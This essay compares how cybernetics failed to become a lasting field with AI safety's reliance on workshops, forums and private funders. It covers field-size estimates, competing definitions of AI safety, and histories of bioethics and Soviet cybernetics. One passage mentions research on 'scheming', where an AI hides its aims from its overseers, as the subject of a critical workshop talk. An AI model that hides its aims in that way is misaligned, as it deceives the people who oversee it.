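# What the fate of cybernetics suggests about AI safety's informal institutions

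## Cybernetics, AI safety and what makes a field last

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book, when eminent mathematicians, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists were meeting regularly to discuss it. It never became a lasting university field in the United States. AI safety, meaning research and policy work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, also grew up largely outside university departments, through invitation-only workshops, online forums and private grants. This resemblance raises the question of whether AI safety's people and ideas could pass into other fields, as those of cybernetics did, until no separate field remains.

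### Feedback and the Macy conferences

A thermostat shows what feedback is. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the device compares it with a setting, say 20 degrees. If the room is colder, the heating comes on, and when the room reaches 20 degrees, it goes off. The heater changes the room's temperature, which in turn controls the heater, so cause and effect form a loop. Delays can cause problems in such a loop. A radiator stays hot for a while after the boiler stops, and a controller that reacts too strongly to late readings will overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way.

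Wiener encountered this fault during the war. In *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*, a Japanese study of how Wiener's idea of cybernetics changed, Sugimoto (杉本) recounts Wiener's work from 1941 with the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device to aim anti-aircraft guns automatically. When they made the feedback too sensitive, the device began to swing violently. Wiener described this to a friend, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and learned that the human body shows the same effect. The three men developed the idea together, and Rosenblueth presented it in May 1942 at a small meeting in New York on cerebral inhibition, organised by officers of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity. The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson were among the listeners.

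McCulloch and Bateson then pressed the foundation for more meetings. Between March 1946 and April 1953 it paid for ten, the Macy conferences, and McCulloch chaired them all. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the meetings lists three titles used before "cybernetics", all built around phrases such as "circular causal systems". The physicist Heinz von Foerster, who was new to English and found the current title cumbersome, proposed the word from Wiener's book at the sixth conference, in 1949. Wiener stopped coming after the seventh.

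It is unclear how much the conferences created. Whitaker (2003) argues in *The Macy Conferences* that the 1942 meeting had already set out the core ideas of circular causality and feedback, and that the later series spread them without adding much. He also points out that the participants still saw themselves as mathematicians or psychologists afterwards, and none called himself a cybernetician. When McCulloch wrote up what the group had agreed on after ten meetings, the main agreement he could report was that "we have learned to know one another a bit better".

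### What the founders left

The fullest short account of what came next is Umpleby's *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008), which sorts the founders' legacy into four research traditions. Umpleby took part in this history and is a former president of the field's American society.

| Founders | What their cybernetics became | Main societies |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, John von Neumann | Computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics | Association for Computing Machinery; American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
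| Norbert Wiener | A branch of electrical engineering, covering control mechanisms from thermostats to assembly lines | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with its Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society |
| Warren McCulloch | "Second-order" cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system under study | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Gregory Bateson, Margaret Mead | Work in anthropology, psychology and family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics; Socio-Cybernetics Group of the International Sociological Association |

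The scheme simplifies the history: Turing, for example, never attended a Macy conference. But it shows that the work with the largest following today took place in computer science and engineering, while the society that kept cybernetics as its whole subject was left with the smaller part. Umpleby dates one of the splits to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, where researchers who wanted to understand the brain parted from those who wanted to write useful programs, and the two groups had little to do with each other afterwards.

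The American Society for Cybernetics (ASC) dates from 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference, and owed more to the Cold War than to those conferences. Some Soviet planners hoped that cybernetics would supply the theory for running a command economy, and the Soviet government funded it generously. After the "missile gap" of the 1960 election campaign, people in Washington began to talk of a "cybernetics gap". A luncheon club whose members came from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, IBM and the computer maker Univac founded the society at the Cosmos Club. A National Science Foundation grant helped it start a journal. According to the University of Illinois Archives, McCulloch was its first elected president.

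The American Society for Cybernetics (ASC) stayed small. It held no meetings in the late 1970s, and a quarrel among its officers led to a rival body in Philadelphia that lasted a few years. After the two reunited, the society usually had fewer than 400 members, by Umpleby's account, and a 1987 decision to focus on second-order cybernetics cut that to about a hundred. The historian of science Andrew Pickering told a meeting of enthusiasts that cybernetics was "a bright and sparkly thing" in the 1940s, 50s and 60s but has since become a backwater (*Pickering's Cybernetics*, 2025).

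Mead had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. At the ASC's first conference, in 1967 (Umpleby dates her remarks to 1968, the year he gives for the printed proceedings), she recalled that the Macy group had hoped for a common language, precise enough for hard human problems and abstract enough to use across disciplines, and had expected real interdisciplinary research to follow. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said. Wiener's book fascinated intellectuals, and for a time its ideas seemed likely to become a general way of thinking, but they did not.

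When Mead made her remark in 1967, the ASC was three years old and the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL), von Foerster's group at the University of Illinois and the leading American centre of the subject, was in its most productive decade. She was therefore mourning the loss of a shared language; the loss of jobs and laboratories came later. In anthropology, her own discipline, the ideas lasted somewhat longer than her remark suggests. History of Anthropology Review describes cybernetics as fizzling out there by the 1970s. Why the movement broke up, and whether it had ever come together, is still disputed.

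### AI safety and its informal base

AI safety took shape as a field from the mid-2010s. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), its first concern was alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, and its intellectual roots lie in writings by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. From the start, much of the work relied on informal institutions: workshops, forums, personal networks and private grants. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace how the field's ideas spread through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The best-known forums are LessWrong, which is open to the public, and its offshoot the Alignment Forum, which has selective membership. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians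 who might join the field, directs newcomers to MATS and SPAR, programmes that pair them with mentors outside the degree system. It also lists funders, including Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers escaped the burdens of academia and perhaps gave up some of its strengths. One of those strengths is having strangers check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to observe that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes formal rules on verification as a remedy.

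Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives the usual estimate of the field's size, about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. For the new totals, he searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then looked at their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. His lists contain 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. A curve fitted to the technical list gives staff growth of 21 per cent a year.

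Readers of the post soon found gaps. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. That leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics elsewhere who work almost entirely on AI safety. The same researcher put the Berkeley centre at about 18 technical FTEs, where the list has 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the list has 30. Other errors inflate the total. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25, guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and Apart Research appears twice. On balance the total is probably too low.

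The growth rate is less certain than the total, at least on the policy side. Of the 489 non-technical FTEs in the list, about 290 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when the estimate for the whole non-technical field was 100. Those organisations have no doubt hired since, but part of the fivefold rise probably comes from a more thorough search.

No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to exist, and the nearest substitute is a count of papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that AI safety papers at a group of research venues rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all the papers those venues accepted, and that the number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. But a machine-learning researcher who publishes one safety paper among several on other subjects adds to this count without adding to McAleese's headcount. The rise could therefore reflect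 a growing separate field, or a subject that machine learning is absorbing. For the companies, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, offers only a rough estimate that everyone who focuses on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

All of these numbers depend on how the field is defined. A simple definition would include every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition fits poorly with how many AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work. It would also make the field far larger than 1,100 people, since it would include much research on bias and everyday reliability.

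### Earlier comparisons of the two

Few people have compared cybernetics with AI safety. The clearest comparison is in a 2016 LessWrong comment, part of a discussion of what had become of cybernetics. One participant argued that the field was still thriving, though not under its own name, because half a dozen other fields used its mathematics. The commenter replied that various disciplines had absorbed parts of cybernetics, but the spirit that connected those parts was gone. The commenter then imagined the same end for the rationality movement, the community around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning and that produced much early discussion of AI safety. In this scenario, some lessons from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, might be accepted in AI research within a few decades, and the movement's driving ethos forgotten.

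The commenter guessed which parts would survive. Management courses would teach ideas that a lecturer can describe, such as the planning fallacy (people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take). They would leave out skills that take practice, such as noticing one's own confusion, because universities are better at describing things than at training people to do them. The suggestion is shrewd and relevant to any field that passes on its craft through mentors. But it is only a forum comment, mainly about the rationality movement and secondarily about AI safety, and it doesn't cover academic posts, funding or journals.

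The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020) draws a different lesson from the same history. It looks back to the Macy conferences for a way of thinking about AI that puts people and society ahead of economic gain. This is advice on how to build AI, and it doesn't address how a research community keeps itself going. No one seems to have published a full comparison of the institutions of cybernetics with those of AI safety.

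### Institutionalization, dispersal and influence

Such a comparison needs a measure other than size. Even by a low count, AI safety has more full-time workers than the ASC usually had members, but a large field can be fragile if all its people depend on the same few arrangements. A field becomes institutionalized as it gains paid posts, students, lasting publication venues, several independent sources of money and successors to its founders. It may have only some of these. The ASC had members and, for a while, a journal, and the BCL produced doctoral graduates, including Umpleby. But the few cybernetics programmes on American campuses usually closed when their founders retired or died.

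The five parts also depend on one another. Graduates who find no posts in the field will take jobs in neighbouring departments and train their own students in those departments' subjects. Without a recognised place to publish, a young researcher has little to show a hiring committee. And where one funder pays for the posts, the training and the meetings, a single decision by that funder can end all three.

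This suggests a question about each company team, government institute, funder, degree programme or other institution that AI safety now relies on: if it disappeared, could people still be trained, paid and published as AI safety researchers, rather than as members of another field? When the ASC stopped meeting in the late 1970s, people from the BCL went to the conferences of the Society for General Systems Research, where they had colleagues and an audience but were guests in another field. An alignment researcher who loses a post and finds work improving the accuracy of commercial models would be in much the same position.

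Dispersal is the movement of a field's people and ideas into other fields until it no longer has posts, training or an agenda of its own. A field can influence others without dispersing. Nearly every science uses statistical methods, for example, and statistics still has its own departments, doctorates and journals. Cybernetics lacked departments of its own, though Umpleby writes that it influenced many subjects, including computer science, robotics, management, political science, biology and music. He adds that because no programmes teach the older work, later researchers tend to reinvent it. His example is the study of complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, whose writers rarely refer to cybernetics.

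It is less clear that "dispersal" is the right word for the Macy group. If, as Whitaker maintains, its members never left their home disciplines, they had no separate field to disperse from, and the term fits the BCL and its graduates better. AI safety has already become a separate field, with hundreds of people paid to work only on it.

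## Why cybernetics broke up

Comparing the institutions of cybernetics with those of AI safety is useful only if institutions affected what happened to cybernetics. If the Macy group split because its members disagreed about what they were studying, university chairs and journals might only have delayed the split. Former participants and historians have offered at least five explanations, which concern two different events: the Macy group's failure to become a single field in the 1940s and 1950s, and the decline of the few specialist centres in the 1970s.

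### Five explanations and their dates

The loss of defence money is the easiest explanation to check. In the early 1970s the Mansfield Amendment cut off government funds for research without a military purpose, including work at the BCL. The cut may have hurt the BCL badly, but it came almost twenty years after the last Macy conference and several years after Mead's remark, so it can't explain the fragmentation she described.

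Umpleby's observation that programmes closed when their founders retired also does little to explain why the Macy group drifted apart, because hardly any programmes existed at the time. Von Foerster opened the BCL in 1958, five years after the last Macy conference, and retired in 1976. One could still argue that the lack of programmes was the problem, and that the members would have built a field if universities had offered them posts in it.

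Whitaker gives reasons to doubt this. He finds little evidence that even the core members were consciously trying to define a new field. They were already eminent in their own disciplines, and they came to discuss how feedback and circular causality applied to their research. The fiercest arguments set neurologists and psychologists against mathematicians and engineers, who were so scornful of psychoanalysis that Whitaker wonders why the psychiatrists kept coming back. The timing of this explanation fits, because the divisions existed from the start. But the explanation is a little circular, because failing to form a new field largely means staying in one's home discipline, and it doesn't explain why the members stayed.

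Umpleby concludes that one reason for the breakup was that the participants never agreed on fundamentals. He relies on a 1996 doctoral dissertation by Eric Dent about the systems sciences, the family of fields that includes cybernetics. Dent argues that after the Second World War these fields expanded science along eight dimensions: causality, determinism, relationships, holism, environment, self-organization, reflexivity and observation. Classical science used none of the new assumptions. Every systems field used at least one, but the combination differed from field to field, so a central issue in one might not arise in another. For example, an engineer can design a thermostat without considering who is observing it, while second-order cybernetics starts from the observer. Each field developed its own language and methods, and the common language that Mead had hoped for never developed.

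Dent was describing a whole family of fields, decades after the Macy conferences, so his scheme may be a better guide to where those fields ended up than to why the Macy participants separated. But it does identify something that was present early.

The last explanation is that artificial intelligence drew away people and money after 1956. The timing is plausible, since Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, writes that cybernetics had fallen out of fashion in Western universities by 1964, the year the ASC was founded. Umpleby's account of the parting at Dartmouth supports the claim that people left, but the separation can't have been complete, because Ray Solomonoff, who stayed for the whole summer, kept a list of participants that includes McCulloch, Bigelow and Ross Ashby, an English cybernetician who later moved to Illinois.

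There is less evidence that AI took funding from cybernetics. Umpleby doesn't claim that it did, and the BCL did much of its best work in the 1960s, with government support, while AI was growing. AI may have hurt cybernetics more by drawing away younger recruits than by taking its funding.

Given these dates, the Macy group's loyalties and disagreements best explain the early break-up. Weak institutions matter more in explaining what happened in the 1970s, when one retirement and one change in the law could cripple the leading centre.

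### Artificial intelligence and Soviet cybernetics

AI started with even less than cybernetics did. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on thinking machines. The foundation had supported Wiener's work with Rosenblueth in the 1940s. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy requested $13,500 for two months and received $7,500 for five weeks. The foundation's officer called the grant a "modest gamble" and admitted that his colleagues found the field hard to grasp.

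In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) remembered the summer as rather disappointing. Some invitees never came, and almost all the others stayed for short periods that didn't all overlap. They did no real joint work and wrote no report. Those who already worked on AI mostly continued with their previous approaches, and those who mainly worked on other problems didn't take up AI.

By these standards the Macy conferences were much better meetings, with a stable core group that met for seven years. Yet McCarthy and Marvin Minsky's proposal for an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) met with enthusiasm in the spring of 1958. McCarthy gives the workshop some of the credit, because it had named the subject and brought it to engineers' attention. The name can't fully explain the difference, since cybernetics also had a famous name.

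AI also had work that a newcomer could pick up. At Dartmouth, Minsky suggested that a program might prove geometry theorems by using a diagram to guide its reasoning. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM liked the idea, and Herbert Gelernter, who had just finished a doctorate in physics, began work on it in September 1956. By 1959 he was an AI researcher with a job, a computer and a working theorem prover. McCarthy advised him on a programming language for the project, and what McCarthy learned led him to start work on Lisp, which became one of the main languages of AI. IBM turned against AI in 1959, but by then MIT had shown interest. Military and corporate money for computing was also growing, and the Rockefeller Foundation's help became less necessary.

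AI researchers also disagreed about fundamentals, but their field survived. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought one of the few working programs to Dartmouth, avoided the name "artificial intelligence" for some years and called their subject "complex information processing". Disagreement may have made it harder for the Macy group to unite, but it doesn't seem enough to break up a field whose members have jobs and problems to work on.

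Soviet cybernetics had far more institutional support than either. While Stalin lived, Soviet journalists and philosophers denounced cybernetics, and a philosophical dictionary still called it a "reactionary pseudoscience" in 1954. Its standing improved the next year, when three mathematicians and a loyal Bolshevik philosopher defended it in a leading journal. As Peters recounts, the state established a Council for Cybernetics in 1959, and in the later 1960s the Academy of Sciences treated cybernetics as one of four divisions of Soviet science. By 1967 it had sections for chemistry, psychology, transport and justice. It also sheltered unorthodox work such as structural linguistics, which could continue as "cybernetic linguistics".

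Despite all this support, researchers did not agree on what cybernetics should be based on. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to base it on information, Andrei Markov on probabilistic causal networks and Aleksei Lyapunov on set theory. In 1964 Igor Poletaev, an information theorist, complained that it was turning into a science of everything. Nikolai Timofeef-Ressovsky, who practised cybernetics himself, once described putting a letter in the wrong envelope as "a complete cybernetics". By the 1970s little more than the name and an interest in computer modelling held the subject together, and in the 1980s "informatics" replaced it.

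Peters argues that the institutions had outgrown the ideas. If he is right, state support was not enough to sustain a shared agenda, and it may have weakened one by attracting people who had only the name in common. But he is cautious about blaming cybernetics itself, noting that many Russian and Soviet technologies, including computing, also stagnated after early innovation. He declines to call the Soviet experiment either a success or a failure. He also describes informatics as a direct heir of cybernetics, so some Soviet cyberneticians may have kept their jobs under a new title even though the field had lost its agenda.

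### Bioethics, cryonics and nanotechnology

Open Philanthropy, AI safety's largest philanthropic funder, has looked for lessons in the history of other fields. For its report *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser studied how several young fields grew or failed to grow. He chose them partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016.

Muehlhauser examined the case of bioethics most closely. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment then raised questions that the profession mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began working on these questions full-time, and philanthropists paid for institutes to house them. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, for example, opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students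 within three years. He estimates that philanthropists spent a total of $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did, and the textbooks came from bioethicists.

Muehlhauser finds the best explanation for the success of the American bioethics institutes in a 2013 history by Robert Baker, who compares the United States with Europe. New medical technology was just as disruptive in Europe, but medical associations there had kept their authority over ethics, and aspiring bioethicists remained second-tier advisers. The American institutes filled a gap that the established profession had left. Cybernetics had no such gap to fill, because neurologists, engineers and psychologists already studied the things cyberneticians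 wanted to explain. Umpleby notes that people in established disciplines often see fields that cross their boundaries as a threat.

Cryonics is the preservation of people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. Philanthropists have sustained both fields for decades, and both remain small. Muehlhauser noticed that early advocates in each field sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists responded by excluding them. According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists changed their professional societies' rules to bar cryonicists, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

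Muehlhauser is unsure how much this hostility mattered, because the central claims of both fields may be wrong. Either way, steady private money was enough for the fields to survive but not to grow. Hostility explains less about cybernetics, because engineers and computer scientists were happy to use its ideas even though Wiener's book had also brought it great publicity.

Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, grew within existing law schools instead. Its main organiser, Henry Manne, ran seminars to teach economics to law professors and judges, and set up fellowships that paid for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools. From the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at leading law schools. Researchers also had plenty of easy work. One early researcher, later dean of the University of Chicago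 Law School, recalled that a major law review could accept an article four days after he first had the idea. The field gained posts, students and money without a department of its own, so a field can last without one.

These histories are too few to support a rule such as "money works when there is a gap to fill". Muehlhauser also chose cases with good written histories, and a field that disappeared after a few workshops is unlikely to have one. AI and bioethics both gained institutions as they grew, which could be because institutions are necessary for growth or because universities and funders prefer fields that are already succeeding. To separate these explanations, someone would have to list young fields before knowing their fate and then follow them. The cases are more useful as counterexamples. Soviet cybernetics and cryonics both count against the idea that support alone is sufficient,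 and Dartmouth counts against the idea that a small, informal start condemns a field.

### How sociologists explain new fields

Sociologists have more general theories of how fields form. In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) argue that psychology became a separate science in nineteenth-century Germany because of the academic job market. Scholars in several countries had similar ideas about studying the mind. In Germany, however, chairs in physiology were becoming scarce, while philosophy had more openings but less scientific prestige. Physiologists such as Wilhelm Wundt moved into philosophy, kept their experimental methods and created a new occupational role, the experimental psychologist. The historian Dorothy Ross criticised this account in 1967, and it may give Wundt too large a part.

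The theory does explain why the Macy participants stayed in their own fields, which Whitaker's explanation did not. They already had secure reputations and would have gained little by becoming cyberneticians. The people who built AI still had to establish their careers. Minsky had finished his doctorate in 1954, and Gelernter had only recently finished his.

Nicholas Mullins's 1973 book on theory groups in American sociology describes four stages in how such groups develop. In the normal stage, researchers with similar interests work separately. They then form a network, writing to one another and reading one another's drafts. In the cluster stage, teachers and students gather at a few places and see themselves as a group. Finally, the group becomes a specialty, with routine ways of publishing and training, and its members take jobs elsewhere.

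Under this scheme, the Macy conferences were a network and the BCL was a cluster, but American cybernetics never securely reached the last stage. Scattering can also be a sign of success under the scheme, if the students who leave a centre teach its subject elsewhere.

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, study collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scientists. They distinguish between such a movement emerging, gaining prestige and achieving some institutional stability. Complaints from high-status scholars about the state of their discipline help a movement to start. To succeed, it also needs jobs and other resources, places to recruit, and a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to its intended audience.

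Cybernetics gained a great deal of prestige but little stability. That is a useful warning, because prestige is easy to mistake for security while it lasts. People in AI safety have been reading about the theory of intellectual movements for some time. Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Scott Frickel about it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*.

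### Which causes AI safety shares

The cause that best fits the 1950s applies least to AI safety, which already has full-time specialists and many newcomers who, unlike the Macy participants, have yet to establish their reputations. AI safety also has a problem to solve, whereas cybernetics offered a general language. A physiologist who learned about feedback at a Macy conference could use the idea in their own field and no longer need the group. Someone who learns a technique from AI safety can also leave with it, but the danger the field exists to prevent remains.

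A shared problem holds people together only if they agree on what it is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. They identify three conceptions in use, each of which excludes different work.

| Conception | What counts as AI safety | What it leaves out or pushes to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems | Work with other aims, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power over AI |
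| Catastrophic | Research mainly or only on catastrophic risks from future systems | Bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy |
| Engineering | Research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks | Philosophical arguments about whether advanced AI would seek power; proposals to license large models |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the safety conception. They argue that it explains why such varied projects belong together, and that it would reduce harm more effectively because each project would be judged on its merits. It would also bring researchers on social harms into closer contact with researchers on catastrophic risks.

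As in Dent's account of the systems sciences, each group in this dispute attends to a different part of the subject, so a question that is urgent for one may hardly arise for another. But Dent's fields differed in their basic assumptions about what science is, whereas the AI safety groups disagree mainly about which harms and methods to include, and they could still share an aim.

How AI safety is defined would also affect how easily the field could disperse. Under the engineering conception, AI safety could become a branch of an older discipline, and many of its technical researchers could carry on much as before. The broad safety conception would include many people who already work in law, philosophy or machine learning and could leave the field without changing jobs. The catastrophic conception gives the field a clearer identity but fewer members.

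Institutionalization won't settle a field's founding dispute by itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect who collaborates with whom and whom policymakers treat as experts, and that these effects grow stronger once journals, funding bodies and departments adopt the boundaries. A forum can leave the dispute open, but the dispute becomes harder to avoid when a university has to decide whom to hire.

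Bioethics offers some reassurance, since theologians, philosophers and lawyers with very different training built a field around the same hospital decisions. But they also benefited because the American medical profession neglected the subject. In Europe, the medical profession kept the subject for itself. AI safety may be closer to the European case, since machine-learning researchers are publishing far more on it than they did in 2020.

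## Invitation-only meetings, online forums and journals

An established profession can keep control of a subject partly because it already runs the conferences and journals where work on that subject earns recognition. Machine-learning researchers who take up AI safety have such conferences and journals, but cyberneticians had to create their own, beginning with private meetings that left almost no written record.

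### How the Macy conferences worked

A few guests joined the core group at each Macy conference. Whitaker writes that guests were often invited because they knew a core member personally or shared that member's outlook. Newcomers therefore tended to reinforce existing camps.

Some guests didn't fit into any camp. Wolfgang Köhler was a leader of Gestalt psychology, which held that people perceive whole patterns rather than separate sensations. The group had looked forward to his talk on perception, but it led only to a heated argument. Köhler didn't want to return, and his colleague Molly Harrower later resigned. The group invited the geneticist Max Delbrück at von Neumann's suggestion, but he found the meeting so unappealing that he never wanted to come back either.

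The guest list also had large gaps. No economist or political scientist took part in any of the ten meetings, although early enthusiasts thought the new ideas especially relevant to both fields. The core group's only sociologist, Paul Lazarsfeld, obtained a separate session for sociologists before the second conference. It gave Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, who later did much to popularise systems thinking in sociology, their only contact with the group. Lazarsfeld dropped out after the fifth conference. Some of the people now most closely linked with cybernetics rarely attended. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came to three meetings, and Ashby was a guest at one.

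Almost no documentation exists for the first five meetings. Von Foerster edited the proceedings of the last five, which have since been published in a new edition. Whitaker notes that these proceedings were long obscure and that accounts of the early years rest on personal recollection. An engineer who heard about the meetings in 1947 could neither attend nor read what the members had said.

In his closing summary, McCulloch wrote that the members had got to know one another and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". This was a modest result after seven years, but it was useful for the purpose of Frank Fremont-Smith, the foundation officer behind the series, who had intended the meetings as an experiment in open discussion between disciplines. The members already had secure careers, so none of them needed a Macy paper to get a job.

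### AI safety's workshops

Two of the meetings that brought AI safety to mainstream AI researchers' attention were also invitation-only. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised both. The first, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, brought academic and industry AI researchers together with specialists in economics, law and ethics. It led to an open letter on research priorities, and Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants. The second, at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, produced 23 principles for the development of AI. Outsiders could read and sign what came out of these meetings, and researchers who had not been in Puerto Rico could apply for the grants, whereas the early Macy conferences offered outsiders nothing comparable.

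The main series today is the Alignment Workshops, which the nonprofit FAR.AI runs. Its list of *Past Events* includes San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore, San Diego, London and, in July 2026, Seoul. FAR.AI often holds the workshops alongside large machine-learning conferences. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* describes a gathering of over 300 researchers in the two days before NeurIPS, and the Seoul workshop accompanied ICML.

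People who want to attend can fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, which includes a warning not to expect a reply. A link to a Google Scholar profile, which lists a researcher's papers and citations, is marked "highly preferred". *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a blog post by someone who attended the London workshop in March 2026, gives some idea of the odds. The writer belonged to a fellowship that accepts fewer than 1 per cent of applicants, and estimated that only about 15 per cent of the fellows who applied for London got in, or about four people.

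The London meeting was much larger and more varied than a Macy conference. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 attendees and lists 34 speakers. Eight worked at Google DeepMind, and six at the UK's AI Security Institute or the European Union's AI Office. The rest came mostly from universities and nonprofits. FAR.AI's event page, *London Alignment Workshop*, sets out a rule that everything at the venue was off the record unless a speaker or participant agreed otherwise. But FAR.AI later posted recordings of the talks online, so the rule mainly protected private conversations.

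Those conversations are a major reason to attend. The fellow who wrote about London scheduled three or four one-to-one meetings a day through an app that listed everyone present, and had others over coffee and meals. Outsiders who watch the recorded lectures miss that chance to find a mentor or an employer.

Invitation-only meetings can still include critics. In his London talk, Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, questioned research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers. He compared this work with the ape-language research of the 1970s and argued that its methods may be circular. The Macy organisers invited critics too, but Köhler's visit ended with people leaving. A workshop that gathers a new audience in each city has less of an inner circle to leave, though the organisers still decide who comes.

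Other meetings are easier to enter. FAR.AI's *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, held in Massachusetts in September 2026 for academics and early-career researchers, was by invitation but accepted applications. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, is free to attend, and its organisers choose attendees from those who apply. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* describes plans for the conference's third meeting, in Berkeley in August 2026, where 150 to 200 attendees could propose and lead their own sessions.

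Conferences with an open call for papers let in people the organisers have never heard of. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in 2025, has an open call. AAAI, the artificial intelligence society in Umpleby's table, also had one for its 2026 conference, which included a separate track on alignment. Review took fourteen weeks, from the full-paper deadline on 1 August 2025 to final decisions on 8 November, and included a first round of rejections and a week for authors to answer reviewers.

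For a newcomer, acceptance at AAAI has an advantage over an invitation to a meeting in London, because a hiring committee that knows nobody in AI safety will recognise it. But the committee will see the paper as a publication in artificial intelligence. The most prestigious open venues belong to that field, which might absorb AI safety.

### Online forums, in the 1970s and now

Cyberneticians had an online forum about forty years before alignment researchers did. In the late 1970s Umpleby, who had moved from Illinois to George Washington University, received a National Science Foundation grant to try electronic communication in small research communities. His group, which discussed general systems theory, was one of nine using a computer conferencing system at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. For three years cyberneticians and systems scientists across the United States, and a few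 in Europe, wrote to one another by email and in group discussions. They connected through telephone modems that at first carried about 30 characters a second.

The grant covered the long-distance telephone charges, but when it ended, the members' universities would not pay them. By Umpleby's account, almost fifteen years passed before academics could afford regular email.

The American Society for Cybernetics held no meetings during these years, so the online group temporarily did the society's job. The group also helped to revive the society. Umpleby says he became the society's president because he had moderated the online discussions, and after a planning meeting in 1980 the society began to organise conferences again. The informal network kept part of the field going through a bad period, but it lasted only as long as a single grant.

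Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and write there. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes of well-regarded users count for more. Only members can post directly to the Alignment Forum, but posts there also appear on LessWrong, where the public can read and discuss them.

According to Transformer, a writer becomes a member by earning "significant trust" from existing members, for example by first posting a lot of good work on alignment to LessWrong. Having a job in alignment isn't enough. Unlike in the Macy system, a stranger can earn a place by writing in public. But insiders still make the decision, and the process favours people with the time and taste for forum writing over, say, a professor who publishes in journals.

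The AI Alignment Forum opened officially in October 2018, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry on the EA Forum, gives these dates and reproduces the launch statement. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the statement, the founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they now thought an online forum more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They hoped it would help researchers with very different approaches, in many organisations, agree on common standards, and help newcomers learn the field.

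The forums are a far better record than anything the Macy group left. A student today can read a 2018 argument about alignment with the objections underneath it. The forums are less reliable as peer review, because nobody has a duty to respond. A post by a well-known researcher may get close attention from several experts, while an unknown writer's proof may get none.

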